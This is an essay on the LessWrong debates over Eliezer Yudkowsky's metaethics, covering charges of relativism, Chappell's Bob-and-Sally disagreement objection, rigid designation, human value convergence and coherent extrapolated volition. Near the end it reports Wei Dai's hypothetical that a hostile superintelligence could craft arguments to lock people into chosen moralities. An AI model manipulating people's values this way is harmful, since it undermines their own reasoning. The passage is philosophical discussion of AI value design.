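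Yudkowsky answered by replacing "good" with what it stands for. The question of why happiness is good then becomes something like "Why does happiness match {happiness + survival + justice + individuality + …}?" He said this was like asking why 4 = 4 rather than why 2 + 2 = 4. On why the big function is right, he said that "that big function" and "right" both refer to the same computation in the listener's own brain, so if we could write out what each stands for, we would find that we had asked why A = A.

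Part of this answer is convincing. A question can seem open merely because we don't know, or can't work out, what our words refer to. People had to discover that water is H₂O, and most of us have to calculate before we know that 7 × 8 × 9 is 504. If nobody can write out the function that "right" stands for, it will seem an open question whether a given description matches that function, even if it does.

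But A = A holds only if both expressions refer to the same function. A commenter, apparently Nick Tarleton, objected that when somebody else says "right", they are referring to their own function, which may differ from the one Yudkowsky calls "that big function". He granted that "Eliezer-rightness" was objective, but thought that people ordinarily also assume everybody means the same thing by "right". He didn't see how this theory, or any sensible one, could allow for that, though this didn't bother him.

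If Tarleton is correct, Yudkowsky has explained why the question of whether his function is right is empty when he asks it himself. But a stranger who asks him may be raising a substantive question, and the answer may be no. Yudkowsky's reply to Moore therefore depends on how much people's values overlap, and it has the same limitation as his reply to Allan when applied to a mind with quite different values.

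### Jadagul's definition

On 20 August, Yudkowsky tried again to answer the charge in *No License To Be Human*. He wrote that although he has a human sort of morality, he did not think that acting in a human way "licenses anything". He compared the mistake of thinking that it does to a mistake in logic. Löb's theorem concerns Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. By this theorem, if the axioms prove the statement "if the axioms prove C, then C is true", they also prove C. So if they proved that statement for every C, they would prove everything, including that 6 is a prime number.

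Larry D'Anna, a commenter who defended Yudkowsky, explained the moral counterpart. A person who accepts the principle "If I think X is right, then X is right", or the same principle about what humans think, can end up thinking that anything is right. This is a reason to leave such principles out of one's morality, as Yudkowsky did. But the critics wanted to know why his function, and not another, was the one called "right". They hadn't accused him of believing that he was infallible.

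D'Anna couldn't understand how anyone could still call Yudkowsky a relativist when Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that what is right doesn't depend on who is asking or on what anyone thinks. D'Anna asked whether the critics would apply the label to everyone who denied that universally compelling arguments exist, or to everyone who denied that morality is a basic ingredient of the universe.

A commenter, apparently Jadagul, answered the charge of relativism with "Yeah, pretty much." Jadagul defined a moral code as a system of rules that compels an agent to act. An absolutist like Kant thinks that one such system is binding and compelling for every rational mind. Jadagul agreed with Yudkowsky that no argument compels all minds, and inferred that no injunction to act does either. He concluded that which injunctions are compelling must depend on the agent, and he took this to be what relativism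 means. He happily called himself a relativist. He said one could avoid the label by claiming that a single code compels all human beings, but he thought that claim was clearly false.

Kantians distinguish between a moral code binding an agent and moving it to act, but Jadagul's argument treats these as the same. A code might bind an agent that it can't move, just as a man can be committed to a conclusion that he refuses to draw. Yudkowsky's function takes only an act as its input, so a killing by a paperclip maximizer is as wrong as any other, although the maximizer doesn't care. Jadagul needs the further premise that a moral code applies only to agents it can move in order to conclude that nothing is right for every agent from the claim that nothing moves every agent. Without this premise, his definition classifies as relativists even people who, like Allan, think that an objective morality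 need not persuade everyone.

Jadagul's better point was about how people use the word "moral". The creatures in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* care about heaps the way we care about right and wrong, and the heaps they consider correct contain a prime number of pebbles. Jadagul thought most people would say the creatures have a moral code that tells them to build prime heaps, whereas Yudkowsky would say they care about primes and not about morality. They disagreed about whether a code is moral because of its role in guiding an agent's choices, as Jadagul held, or because of what it is about, as Yudkowsky held.

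### The argument resumes in 2010

The dispute resumed on LessWrong in the comments on Roko's *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. A commenter called Komponisto told Yudkowsky that the public's name for the view they shared was moral relativism. He thought that referring to particular agents, namely humans, was enough to make the theory relativist. He illustrated what he called the chauvinism objection with the Babyeaters, aliens in a story by Yudkowsky who think it right to eat their children. If they prefer one thing and we prefer another, why should we do what we prefer? Komponisto thought the correct answer was "because that's what we prefer". He expected people to dislike it, partly because it seems to let one human culture override another with different values.

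Yudkowsky agreed that this answer was relativism but denied that it was his. He said the correct answer is that children shouldn't die, and should live and be happy and have fun, which doesn't refer to humans or their preferences. He granted that human beings find such considerations compelling because of how their brains work, and that this helps to explain why they save children, but he denied that it is part of what makes saving children right. Similarly, good eyesight may explain why you noticed the smoke, but your reason for leaving the building is that it is on fire. Yudkowsky said that if he counted human psychology among the things that make an act right, he would have to agree with relativists that eating babies would be right if we wanted to do it.

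One commenter observed that a relativist of that sort is really an absolutist whose one universal rule is to do whatever your species collectively wills. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that if he was going to be an absolutist anyway, he saw no reason to be that kind.

Komponisto still objected that it could hardly be a coincidence that the function Yudkowsky called "right" was the one humans happen to have. He compared the theory to an AI program that might make the machine save children without mentioning human values, even though the programmers would have had to look at their own brains to decide what to put in it. He concluded that Yudkowsky's morality did not depend on humans but that his "metamorality" did. This distinction is helpful, and it allows both men to be correct about the part of the question they were discussing.

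Another commenter thought the remaining disagreement was largely about definitions. A relativist calls any system of values a morality if it would compel some agent after full reflection. Yudkowsky reserved the word "morality" for the system that compels humans, so he used it where other relativists would say "the morality that humans in fact have". The commenter preferred the relativist's usage because it leaves open whether all humans have the same morality.

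Yudkowsky didn't accept that the dispute was verbal. He told Roko that Roko had understood perhaps 75 per cent of the theory but had completely missed something in the rest. He thought his opponents misunderstood him rather than disagreed with him. One of them replied that he felt the same about Yudkowsky. He said he fully understood that changing humans wouldn't change what is right, but that Yudkowsky had singled out one computation among many and had chosen it by looking at human brains.

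The most awkward objection in the thread concerned translation. Yudkowsky had said that a computer that translates the Babyeaters' word as "morality" has made an error, because morality is about saving babies. With a correct translation, they would agree with us about what is moral and we would agree with them about what is "babyeating". A commenter applied this reasoning to Spaniards. We could say that morality is about protecting freedoms, that the Spanish word *ética* is about honouring family duties, and that translating it as "ethics" is a mistake. This is absurd, since *ética* obviously means ethics, even if Spaniards have different priorities. He added that a defender of slavery could have dismissed the abolitionists in the same way, even though they spoke the same language.

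Yudkowsky could answer that English and Spanish speakers share the same underlying function and would largely agree after hearing all the arguments, whereas the Babyeaters would never agree with humans. That would give a reason to treat the cases differently, but it would also make a correct translation depend on predicting what two peoples would believe after enormous amounts of reflection. Translators render a word as "morality" without any such prediction, because they see people use it to praise and blame, decide what to do, and bring up their children.

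### Desires that fix the meaning of a word

In 2011 Chappell gave a short reconstruction of the theory, which many LessWrong readers found clearer than the original. He distinguished what a word refers to from why it refers to that. On his reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things like happiness and survival. The word has this meaning because the speaker desires X, Y and Z, or would desire them after some kind of idealisation, but it does not refer to those desires.

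Chappell said that Yudkowsky wanted to use "right" as a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "The tallest person in the world" is not rigid, because it could have referred to somebody else if history had gone differently. Many philosophers think "water" is rigid. On their view, the liquid's familiar role in rivers and rain helped to fix what the word refers to, which is H₂O. If some other liquid filled the rivers in another possible world, it would not be water.

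The same reasoning applies to the pill that would give Yudkowsky the desires of a killer. His current desires fix what "right" refers to, so when he describes a future in which he has a killer's desires, the word still refers to happiness and survival. Chappell counted this as a virtue of the theory, because if right acts were simply those that satisfy our desires, we could do right by giving ourselves desires that are easy to satisfy. He also thought it an advantage that the theory needs nothing beyond the natural world.

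But Chappell was not persuaded. He imagined a version of himself, KillerRichard, who has a serial killer's terminal values and says "Murder is right!" On Yudkowsky's theory, KillerRichard's desires determine what his words refer to, so his sentence is true in his slightly different language, and he and the ordinary Richard are talking past each other. KillerRichard's "right" is the R′ that the man could define after taking the pill. Chappell thought the theory left no room for fundamental disagreement, a complaint he had first made in 2008 with the example of Bob and Sally.

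He also objected that if my fundamental values determine what "right" means, I can know without investigation that they are right, and he found this infallibility implausible. In an adequately objective theory, he thought, preferences wouldn't even fix what "right" refers to. He said the theory had moved the lump under the rug without getting rid of it.

A sympathetic commenter called this an excellent summary and replied to both objections. The first reply was that people can still make moral mistakes, because introspection is unreliable and they can be wrong about their own terminal values. The second was that no theory could be as objective as Chappell wanted, because information about morality exists only in the minds of complex agents. The first reply allows for ordinary mistakes, but Chappell's objection was that under the theory a person's fundamental values, whatever they turn out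 to be, can't be mistaken. The second reply, if correct, doesn't make Yudkowsky's theory any less relativist. As Chappell observed, it might equally lead someone to error theory.

Chappell had raised the same issue with D'Anna in 2008. D'Anna had said that asking how "right" came to refer to rightness was like asking why "green" means green instead of zebra. Chappell answered that he was asking how the concept, together with the facts, picks out a property, as our concept of water picks out H₂O, not how a sound became attached to a concept. He said Yudkowsky might have found the right property, but the procedure for picking it out seemed "all wrong".

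Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with rigid designation in 2012. He said that someone who thinks of Euclidean geometry on hearing the sound "numbers" isn't doing anything false, and has merely associated the sound with a different subject. He took the philosophers to be claiming that words have some intrinsic power to refer. A commenter explained that rigidity doesn't depend on whether different people use a word the same way. "George Washington" refers to the same man in every situation we describe, even if his parents named him something else in that situation, and other people can still call their dog George Washington. Chappell agreed that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the term.

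He then restated his reading and asked whether it captured Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky answered that it "does sound good to me", but wanted a version that didn't use the word "reference". He was uneasy with the idea of explaining how our moral concepts came to pick out these particular properties. To him it sounded like asking how adding one came to pick out the natural numbers. He would rather explain how moral concepts came to have the power to move us.

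His preference makes sense if morality is a subject like arithmetic, which is there to think about whether or not anyone cares. Evolution then explains why we are interested in it. But we can identify arithmetic without mentioning ourselves, and nobody has managed to do that with the big computation. People have identified it only as the one that humans, or some of them, carry in their heads, which is why Chappell thought there had to be an explanation of how the word came to refer to it.

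### What would make it relativism

Yudkowsky is not a relativist in the sense of believing that what a person ought to do depends on that person's values or those of their society. In his sense of the word, murder is wrong even when a psychopath commits it or a whole society approves of it. He also rejects the view that a change in our attitudes would change which acts are right, as the pill example shows. Most people who condemn relativism probably have these definitions in mind, and under them D'Anna was right to defend him.

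The theory is relativist if the label covers any view on which one speaker can truly call an act right while another truly calls it wrong, because their values make "right" refer to different things. On Chappell's reading, the two Richards are in this situation, and nothing in Yudkowsky's replies changes that. He could only insist that KillerRichard isn't making a moral claim. If someone from England says that football is played mostly with the feet and an American says the opposite, we don't conclude that the truth about football is relative, because they are using the same word for two different games and don't contradict each other.

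Whether that comparison is fair depends on what makes a word a moral word. One view is that moral words are about particular things, such as happiness, fairness and people staying alive. KillerRichard is then not talking about morality, and Yudkowsky is no relativist. Another view is that a word is moral if agents use it to decide how to live. In that case KillerRichard's "right" is as much a moral word as ours, and there are as many moralities as there are kinds of agent. The way we translate *ética* supports the relativist reading, because we identify the word by how it is used and leave open what Spaniards will say about particular acts. But there is also support for Yudkowsky's position, since few people would accept "stack pebbles in prime heaps" as a moral principle, even if someone earnestly lived by it.

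## The objection from moral disagreement and moral error

Chappell based his main objection on a difference between verbal and moral disputes. Two people who use "football" for different games can stop arguing as soon as somebody points this out, but people who argue about abortion don't stop when they learn that their values differ, and most would be puzzled to hear that they had been discussing different subjects. Yudkowsky quoted the objection at the top of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* and spent the rest of the post answering it.

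### Bob and Sally

In Chappell's example, Bob says "Abortion is wrong" and Sally says "No, it isn't." He argued roughly as follows:

1. Bob and Sally disagree with each other.
2. On Yudkowsky's theory, Bob's statement is true if and only if Bob's own moral standard prohibits abortion.
3. Bob's standard does prohibit abortion, and Sally need not dispute that.
4. So if the theory is correct, Bob and Sally don't disagree.
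5. But they do disagree, so whatever the theory describes, it isn't morality.

The objection relies on the unstated assumption that Sally's "wrong" refers to her standard, just as Bob's refers to his. Suppose Bob, who is tall, says "I am tall," and Sally, who is short, says "I am not tall." The sentences look contradictory, but both are true because "I" refers to a different person in each. On Chappell's reading, "wrong" would work similarly. Yudkowsky fixed the word to the speaker's present values, but that doesn't make it refer to the same thing when Bob and Sally use it.

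According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many modern appeals to moral disagreement come from relativists and other opponents of moral realism, but some philosophers have used it to support realism. Chappell's argument supports realism because people can contradict each other only if they are talking about the same thing, and they are not if each is talking about a private standard.

### Being wrong about one's own morality

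Yudkowsky agreed that people disagree about morality. He wrote that moral disagreement, error and progress, even about terminal values, were the main things driving his theory, and that building a Friendly AI would be simple without them. In his view, two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and can be wrong about it. He thought Chappell had ruled out error by assuming that nobody could dispute what Bob's standard prohibits.

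Yudkowsky's best guess was that Chappell had pictured Bob's morality as a list of Bob's stated opinions. "Abortion is wrong" would be on the list, and Bob could hardly be mistaken about that. Yudkowsky meant a compact specification from which verdicts follow. He compared it to a Turing machine with six states and two symbols that writes about 4.64 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops. Twelve short rules describe this machine completely, but the observable universe doesn't contain enough atoms to write out the result. Someone who had read all twelve rules might easily think that the machine stops after a few hundred steps. Similarly, Bob can have a morality and be wrong about what it implies.

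Bob might, for example, have his facts wrong. If he believes that a fetus is aware of the outside world and then learns that it isn't, he may drop his objection to abortion without changing any terminal value. He might also have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. Without that confusion, he would no longer be tempted to talk about "the beginning of life" and would state a different rule about which things matter in themselves. Yudkowsky counted this as correcting an error, even though it changes the terminal values Bob professes, because Bob would be responding to an argument that was valid all along but hard to find.

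Other errors are harder for Bob to detect. Suppose he grew up a Christian and now thinks his upbringing shouldn't influence his moral judgements. The considerations he accepts might add up to +1 for permitting abortion, but if his upbringing adds −2 without his noticing, he arrives at −1 and sincerely reports that his values prohibit it. Or he might think that God's word determines what is right and that God forbids abortion in the Bible. Yudkowsky called this a metaethical mistake, which produces many mistaken moral rules that Bob would give up if he understood the universe correctly.

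These examples show that Bob can be wrong about his own morality in a fairly deep way. The upbringing example also raises the problem of what determines which influences belong to Bob's morality and which distort it. Yudkowsky defers to Bob's own view, but Bob could be wrong about that too. Yudkowsky mentioned that he and Hanson seemed to disagree about how far to trust Bob's account of his own morals.

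### Whether they are asking the same question

For Bob and Sally to disagree, they must also be talking about the same thing. Yudkowsky has them check this in a deliberately unrealistic dialogue. Bob thinks most humans ought to be persuadable that abortion is wrong. Sally thinks most would come to agree with her if they knew the same facts and had heard the same arguments. They admit that neither can find a complete standard by introspection. But Bob is willing to treat it as one question if their standards are similar "up to the third decimal place", or similar enough to give the same answer about abortion. Sally agrees to do so until somebody proves otherwise, and they conclude that at least one of them is mistaken.

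As an exception, Bob says that if their standards differ in a way no argument could resolve, they are both wrong to think they mean the same thing by "right".

If "wrong" refers to each speaker's own standard, there are four possibilities.

| Bob's standard | Sally's standard | Bob: "It is wrong" | Sally: "It isn't wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibits abortion | Prohibits abortion | True | False |
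| Permits abortion | Permits abortion | False | True |
| Prohibits abortion | Permits abortion | True | True |
| Permits abortion | Prohibits abortion | False | False |

Chappell assumed that Bob's standard prohibits abortion and Sally's permits it. Yudkowsky thought we can't assume this about two ordinary people. If their standards give the same verdict, one of them has said something false, which seems to be the disagreement Chappell thought was missing.

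But a shared verdict isn't enough for two people to contradict each other. Suppose Bob and Sally are both tall. Bob says "I am tall," and Sally, who has misjudged her height, says "I am not tall." Her statement is false, but it doesn't contradict his. Yudkowsky also needs human standards to be so similar that they count as one subject, and his remark about decimal places suggests how that could work. One person might call a building tall if it reaches 100 metres, and another might require 101. They can still disagree about whether a distant tower is tall if one thinks it is 60 metres high and the other thinks it is 200. The difference between their definitions matters only if the tower's height is between 100 and 101 metres. Yudkowsky's reply to Chappell works if most of our moral disputes are like the one about the tower, but it fails if human standards differ in their verdicts on abortion.

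Yudkowsky didn't extend this reply to machines. When a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer act differently, he said, they aren't disagreeing about anything. They are only different optimization processes, meaning systems that steer the world towards different outcomes. He thought they don't even disagree about what they should do, because once you take away every particular standard, there is no pure "should" left to disagree about.

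Yudkowsky considered it extreme to say that another human being does not share our frame of reference. He argued that even psychopaths share it if they would choose, once fully informed, to take a pill that cured them, though he allowed that some might refuse. One commenter thought it far more extreme to claim that not one of 6.5 billion people was a stable psychopath. Another, Steven, wondered whether Yudkowsky had rediscovered the ordinary distinction between immoral people, who get a shared standard wrong, and amoral people, who follow a different one.

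### When the standards really differ

Chappell replied in the comments that he hadn't meant to rule out disputes about a person's moral commitments. They just weren't in dispute in his imagined case, where Bob's standard really does prohibit abortion. He thought Bob and Sally could still disagree, and not just talk past each other, even if one or both were impervious to rational argument. He called this a datum, and said that denying it was at least a significant drawback of the theory.

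Yudkowsky had considered this case in his post and accepted that such a pair would only think they disagreed. He also objected to Chappell's use of moral disagreement as a premise. He said Chappell was treating an intuition as a direct view of the truth, when he could claim only that it seemed true. This is a fair warning, but a theory that denies something seemingly obvious should explain why it seems obvious. Yudkowsky could explain that if people usually share a standard, they will naturally treat every moral dispute as a disagreement, including the rare dispute between people whose standards differ.

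Chappell returned to the example in 2011, when LessWrong readers discussed his summary of the theory. Bob's opponent was now called Jane, and neither would change their mind whatever they learned. Chappell granted that Yudkowsky could explain their disagreement in attitude, meaning that Bob wants one thing and Jane wants another. But he wanted the theory to allow them to disagree in judgement as well, so that at least one of them is mistaken. He thought people with quite different values could share the concept of morality, because they all aspire to make their judgements fit a standard outside themselves.

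One reader objected that Chappell's summary had left out the computation, which gives people plenty of room to be wrong and to disagree. Chappell answered that this improved the theory in degree, not in kind, and compared such errors to mistakes about the best means to a shared end. He thought we can sensibly doubt whether even the values we would hold after ideal reflection are on the right track.

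Another participant found that he did have this doubt, and thought that accommodating it would mean retreating quite a bit from Yudkowsky's position. Someone else said he would be satisfied with an AI that correctly followed his values, whether or not they were right by any other criterion. That preference may be sensible, but it doesn't show that the doubt is confused.

A participant asked Chappell how a disagreement that nothing could resolve, even in principle, differs from talking past each other. Chappell could answer that both people are trying to describe the same external standard, and that both fail if there is no such standard. He told another reader, who doubted that objective morality exists, to become an error theorist. On his view, then, Bob and Jane still disagree even if there are no moral facts, but they are arguing about something that doesn't exist.

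Chappell and Yudkowsky disagreed less about machines than their examples suggest. A commenter described a machine that searches for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture and turns everything around it into computing equipment. The commenter predicted that it would never share Chappell's intuition that one shouldn't kill babies. Chappell said he wasn't predicting that it would. He didn't think every intelligent agent must have concepts like "ought", only that a radically different agent could have them and apply them to different things. He could therefore accept that a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer aren't disagreeing, as long as neither has a concept of "ought".

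### Sharing a subject without sharing a standard

Philosophers have long argued about similar cases. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet much like ours, where people use "right" and "wrong" to guide and criticise conduct. Our use of the words responds to the consequences of acts, while theirs responds to whether an act breaks certain rules. If a word refers to whatever feature governs its use, then we and they are talking about different things. Horgan and Timmons expected us to feel instead that we and they disagree about what is right.

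Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, observe that critics often accuse moral naturalists, who think moral facts are part of the natural world, of being unable to make sense of moral disagreements between communities. The critics typically blame the naturalists' account of how words get their meanings. Yudkowsky's theory is open to the same criticism, except that under his theory a community could be as small as one person.

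A naturalist could reply that people can disagree even when they use a word differently. Two sports fans who know all the facts about a racehorse might still argue about whether it is an athlete. They are arguing about how to use the word, which matters if there is a prize for athlete of the year. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have argued that many moral disputes could work this way. Bob and Sally would then be arguing about what to count as "wrong", which matters because people punish and condemn what they call wrong. Yudkowsky could adopt this reply, which explains why the argument doesn't end when Bob and Sally discover that their standards differ. It wouldn't satisfy Chappell, because neither Bob nor Sally need have a false belief.

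Disagreement can also cast doubt on Chappell's external standard. One commenter in 2011 found it hard to deny that pain is bad, but didn't think there were enough facts of this kind to build an ethical system. He asked what counts as pain, how to weigh one person's pain against the annoyance of many others, and how to treat identical copies of a person. Another commenter compared this to arithmetic, where axioms leave some questions unsettled but we still think there is a definite subject. The first replied that nearly everyone accepts the same axioms for the natural numbers, and that he would expect similar agreement about morality if it were objective.

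This is some evidence against moral realism, but its strength is easy to exaggerate. A month after the exchange about Bob and Sally, Enoch (2008) examined several arguments from disagreement against realism in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* He concluded that some clearly fail, and that others raise a challenge but give no reason to think realists can't meet it.

### How much of a standard people share

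Yudkowsky's reply to Chappell depends on how similar people's values are. A commenter, apparently Larry D'Anna, gave the genetic argument for what Yudkowsky called the psychological unity of humankind. Complex mental machinery needs many genes that work together. In a species that reproduces sexually, each child receives a new mixture of genes, so a gene that depends on others can hardly spread unless nearly everyone already has those others. Suppose the machinery needs five genes, each inherited independently and carried by a tenth of the population. Only one person in 100,000 has all five, so natural selection can hardly favour the combination. If 99 per cent of people carry each gene, about 95 per cent have the full set. So we should expect complex machinery to be nearly universal, apart from differences between the sexes, while individuals differ in simpler ways.

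For this reason, Yudkowsky didn't expect values to divide Muslims from Christians. If any groups did differ in the kind of values that people enforce on others, he expected them to be groups such as babies, adult men, adult women, and people with particular kinds of brain damage. A commenter addressed as ZM asked whether Yudkowsky didn't have more in common with Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist writer, than with Osama bin Laden. Someone explained that Yudkowsky meant the values people would have after extrapolation. Steven expected cultural differences to disappear as people learned about the other cultures they could have grown up in. Another reader doubted that this makes sense, because if the baby he once was had grown up in a radically different culture, it would have become somebody else.

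The genetic argument is a good reason to think people have similar mental machinery, but similar machinery doesn't guarantee similar values. One commenter imagined a machine that copies whatever object someone gives it. If you give one machine a paperclip and an identical machine a pencil, the first becomes a paperclip maximizer and the second a pencil maximizer. If upbringing does something similar to people, Bob and Sally could have identical machinery and still have the different standards Chappell described.

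Small differences in values might also matter a great deal if an AI affects everyone. One commenter gave the example of a difference worth a billionth of a human life, which adds up to one life over a billion lives.

Roko thought that people have to use general intelligence to answer moral questions their ancestors never faced. On those questions, he expected little more agreement among humans than among rational AIs, apart from agreement caused by shared human biases. He cited the disagreements among atheists, Christians and Muslims, and between consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and people who think some acts are wrong whatever the results. The religious examples are weaker, because religions make factual claims that can be false. A later defender of convergence said that Catholicism wouldn't survive reflection, so he didn't expect a Catholic's extrapolated values to differ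 from a utilitarian's. But people can agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about whether only results matter.

A commenter called Mike tried to test the point with steak. He avoided it because he was unsure what his own morality implied about it and thought cows might feel pain and fear death. He asked whether any facts from brain scans or experiments on cattle would lead him and a steak-eater to agree. One reader accepted his claims for the sake of argument and still found eating steak reasonable. The commenter Unknown said much the same. When Yudkowsky asked whether he would eat Yoda, the wise alien from *Star Wars*, Unknown answered that he would eat sentient creatures but not intelligent ones.

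These readers seem to disagree about how much a cow's suffering matters, more than about cows themselves. Yudkowsky could still say that they share a morality and that some of them haven't worked out what it implies. The problem is that he could say this about any disagreement, however long it lasted.

Ancient slavery is a harder case. A later LessWrong commenter said it was preposterous to think the ancients accepted slavery because they didn't understand how much slaves suffered. Roman soldiers and poor citizens often became slaves themselves, and many Romans were former slaves or descended from them. They still didn't think slavery was immoral, whereas white Americans who were in no danger of enslavement campaigned to abolish it. Evidently, knowing what slavery was like wasn't enough to make people condemn it. But the Romans hadn't heard the abolitionists' arguments, so we can't tell what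 they would have thought if they had.

Virge, another commenter, asked how sure Yudkowsky was that most moral disagreements come from missing information, an inability to work through it, or defects in the people who disagree. Virge also asked whether he would tell a gay person that, if fully informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation. Yudkowsky answered that we would enforce only some of our values on others, and that the ones he would enforce didn't include a taste for pepperoni pizza or a view about sexual orientation. D'Anna said that homosexuality is a defect from an evolutionary point of view, but not from a human, moral one. Virge replied that the evolutionary point of view was irrelevant to how individual people's moral computations differ, and accused Yudkowsky of explaining diversity away as defects.

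Setting aside private values removes some apparent disagreements. A commenter in another thread imagined Bob as a devoted family man and Sally as an athlete. The two could agree that Bob should go to his sister's concert and that Sally should exercise instead of helping to plan her brother's wedding. But people who argue about abortion usually mean their answers to apply to everyone, so setting aside private values won't settle their dispute.

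The pill for psychopaths prompted another argument. Yudkowsky said that if he learned that his ability to care about others was damaged, he would want the pill because he valued humanity and didn't want to be alone in an unoccupied part of mind design space. A reader replied that his ability to believe in a personal creator was damaged compared with other humans', and asked whether he wanted a pill for that too. Presumably he didn't, so wanting to be like other people can't be his whole reason for taking the first pill. He must already care about caring, and some psychopaths may not. Other commenters suspected that many ordinary people would take a pill to become psychopaths if they could avoid the social consequences.

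After many such comments, Yudkowsky complained that people were attributing to him views he didn't hold. He did "not assert that all humans end up in the same moral frame of reference", whatever the method of extrapolation. He thought only that people usually underestimate psychological unity, and that we shouldn't take modern culture at face value, since we may be no closer to a finished morality than the ancient Greeks were. This position is easier to defend, but it weakens his answer to Chappell. If some people's standards really differ, they are in the situation Chappell described, and the theory implies that they don't disagree.

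Yudkowsky had already proposed that, if people want different things, an AI should extrapolate the volition of humanity as a whole and act on the wishes that cohere. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Roko said he would include only people whose outlook was fairly similar to his own, perhaps a thousand to a million of them. Yudkowsky replied that Roko was far too confident in his own wisdom. Archimedes, he said, might have thought that the fate of humanity depended on whether an AI extrapolated the values of Syracuse or those of the Romans attacking it, but hardly anyone can now remember how their philosophies differed.

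It is a good argument for humility and suggests that differences that once seemed enormous can later look trivial. But Syracuse and Rome both kept slaves, and Chappell would want to be able to say that they were wrong to do so even if their acceptance of slavery had survived all possible reflection.

### Whether the order of the arguments matters

The theory might also have trouble with a single person's values. Under *The Meaning of Right*, a commenter called Marcello questioned the idea that our present values approximate the ones we would have if we heard all the arguments, because he wasn't convinced that hearing them all would lead even one person to a definite set of values. He argued that evolution assembled our values piecemeal, and that they aren't an orderly system like arithmetic. Which arguments you came to trust might depend on the order in which you heard them or your mood at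 the time. When parts of the mind conflict, which one prevails could depend on whether you had just drunk a cup of coffee.

Suppose Bob hears two incompatible arguments about abortion. One concludes that only beings with experiences have rights, and the other that every human organism has them from conception. If he trusts whichever he hears first and uses it to reject the other, whether he permits abortion will depend on the order in which he hears them. It is then unclear what his morality implies about abortion. Marcello called each place where someone's reflection might settle a basin of attraction, like a valley that a ball can roll into, and asked what we should do if there are several basins, or none.

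Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI should act only where coherence exists. He later explained that he called his proposal "coherent" because the AI should act only on the coherent parts of a person's extrapolated wishes, not because he assumed those wishes would all be coherent. If someone's reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them itself.

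Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about such questions on LessWrong, asked why we should expect any coherence. He argued that few possible computations give the same answer regardless of the order of their inputs, and he saw plenty of evidence that human morality isn't one of them. He suggested that a hostile superintelligence might craft an argument that made you adopt one morality and ignore every later argument, then do the same to somebody else with a different morality. When someone, apparently Yudkowsky, suggested that most people wouldn't want to be turned into paperclips, Dai replied that they hadn't yet heard the argument that would make them want it. He added that humans, though not very inventive, have already produced a movement for voluntary human extinction.

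The same person asked whether Dai thought people could end up anywhere, with no clusters among the conclusions they would reach by hearing arguments in different orders. Dai thought this was possible. He also thought there might be a cluster that was morally irrelevant, because human minds did not evolve to hear every possible moral argument. He asked whether Yudkowsky would let the AI go ahead if most paths led to voluntary extinction.

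Yudkowsky's answer to Marcello may be adequate as a rule for an AI, which can refrain from acting. But it doesn't save his reply to Chappell, which requires Bob to be right or wrong about what his own morality says. The Turing machine has a definite output even though nobody can write it out. If Bob's verdict depends on the order in which he hears the arguments, there may be no definite verdict for him to be wrong about. Yudkowsky could restrict "wrong" to acts that Bob would condemn regardless of the order, but then many of the questions people argue about might have no answer.

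In 2024, a LessWrong participant collected many objections to coherent extrapolated volition, beginning with Marcello's, which the participant said nobody had ever convincingly addressed. Another came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who had pointed out that there is no canonical way to make a human more intelligent. Anyone who describes what a person would think if they were smarter has to choose which changes to make to that person, and different choices might lead to different conclusions.

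Another participant thought Yudkowsky and others had already answered Marcello well enough. He quoted a commenter called orthonormal, who imagined a thousand copies of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano living comfortably together and discussing what an AI should do, with the AI acting only when a large majority of them approved. A small change to this procedure might lead to a quite different future, but orthonormal would be fairly happy with any of these futures chosen at random. He argued that there may be no single right answer, but some answers are still better than paperclips. Someone else compared reflection to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small dips up close. He suggested stopping at a moderately superhuman amount of thought, while the general direction was still clear.

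These are sensible replies about what to build, since a person can reasonably prefer many different futures to a world of paperclips, but they don't explain what would make any of the resulting values correct. A more recent critic objected that an idealised self's findings might just be facts about what that self would think, which he didn't see as illuminating metaethics. He also asked why, if the findings are supposed to be discoveries about objective ethics, the idealised self would be an authority on it, especially if different people's idealised selves diverged.

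The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has suggested that people's values might diverge so much that most humans are like paperclip maximizers relative to one another. He considers this plausible even though people share bodies, genes and much of their culture, because small differences in values can become large once somebody systematises them and pursues them to the limit. If so, Yudkowsky's "extreme" description of people with nothing to argue about could be true of Bob and Sally, and they wouldn't be able to tell by arguing.

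## What Yudkowsky answered and what he put off

Chappell's complaint about Bob and Sally was one of the few objections Yudkowsky answered with a whole post. He answered others in a comment, left some for his readers to answer, and often said he would address a point later. He usually wrote something later, since he was posting almost every day, but it didn't always address the question he had postponed.

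### The promises he made in June

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, after arguing that validity and objectivity can't depend on persuading every mind, Yudkowsky said he would return to the theme, and he soon did. On 1 July, in *Created Already In Motion*, he used Lewis Carroll's dialogue about modus ponens to argue that a mind must already have some way of getting from one belief to another before an argument can affect it. A week later, in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he asked how we can defend our most basic assumptions. He answered that we should examine them with the best reasoning we have, because we have nothing else to examine them with. This explains why he went on trusting Bayesian reasoning, which a reader had asked about in June, but it wouldn't persuade a mind with different starting assumptions.

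He had also said that people who hope a free AI will find virtue by itself misunderstand freedom, and that there was "more to follow, of course". Part of it came on 13 July in *Rebelling Within Nature*, where he argued that when we reject something evolution gave us, we do it with other things evolution gave us. The same would presumably be true of an AI and what its builders gave it. Another part came only in September, when he described at length, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, how he had once expected a superintelligence to find the right goals for itself.

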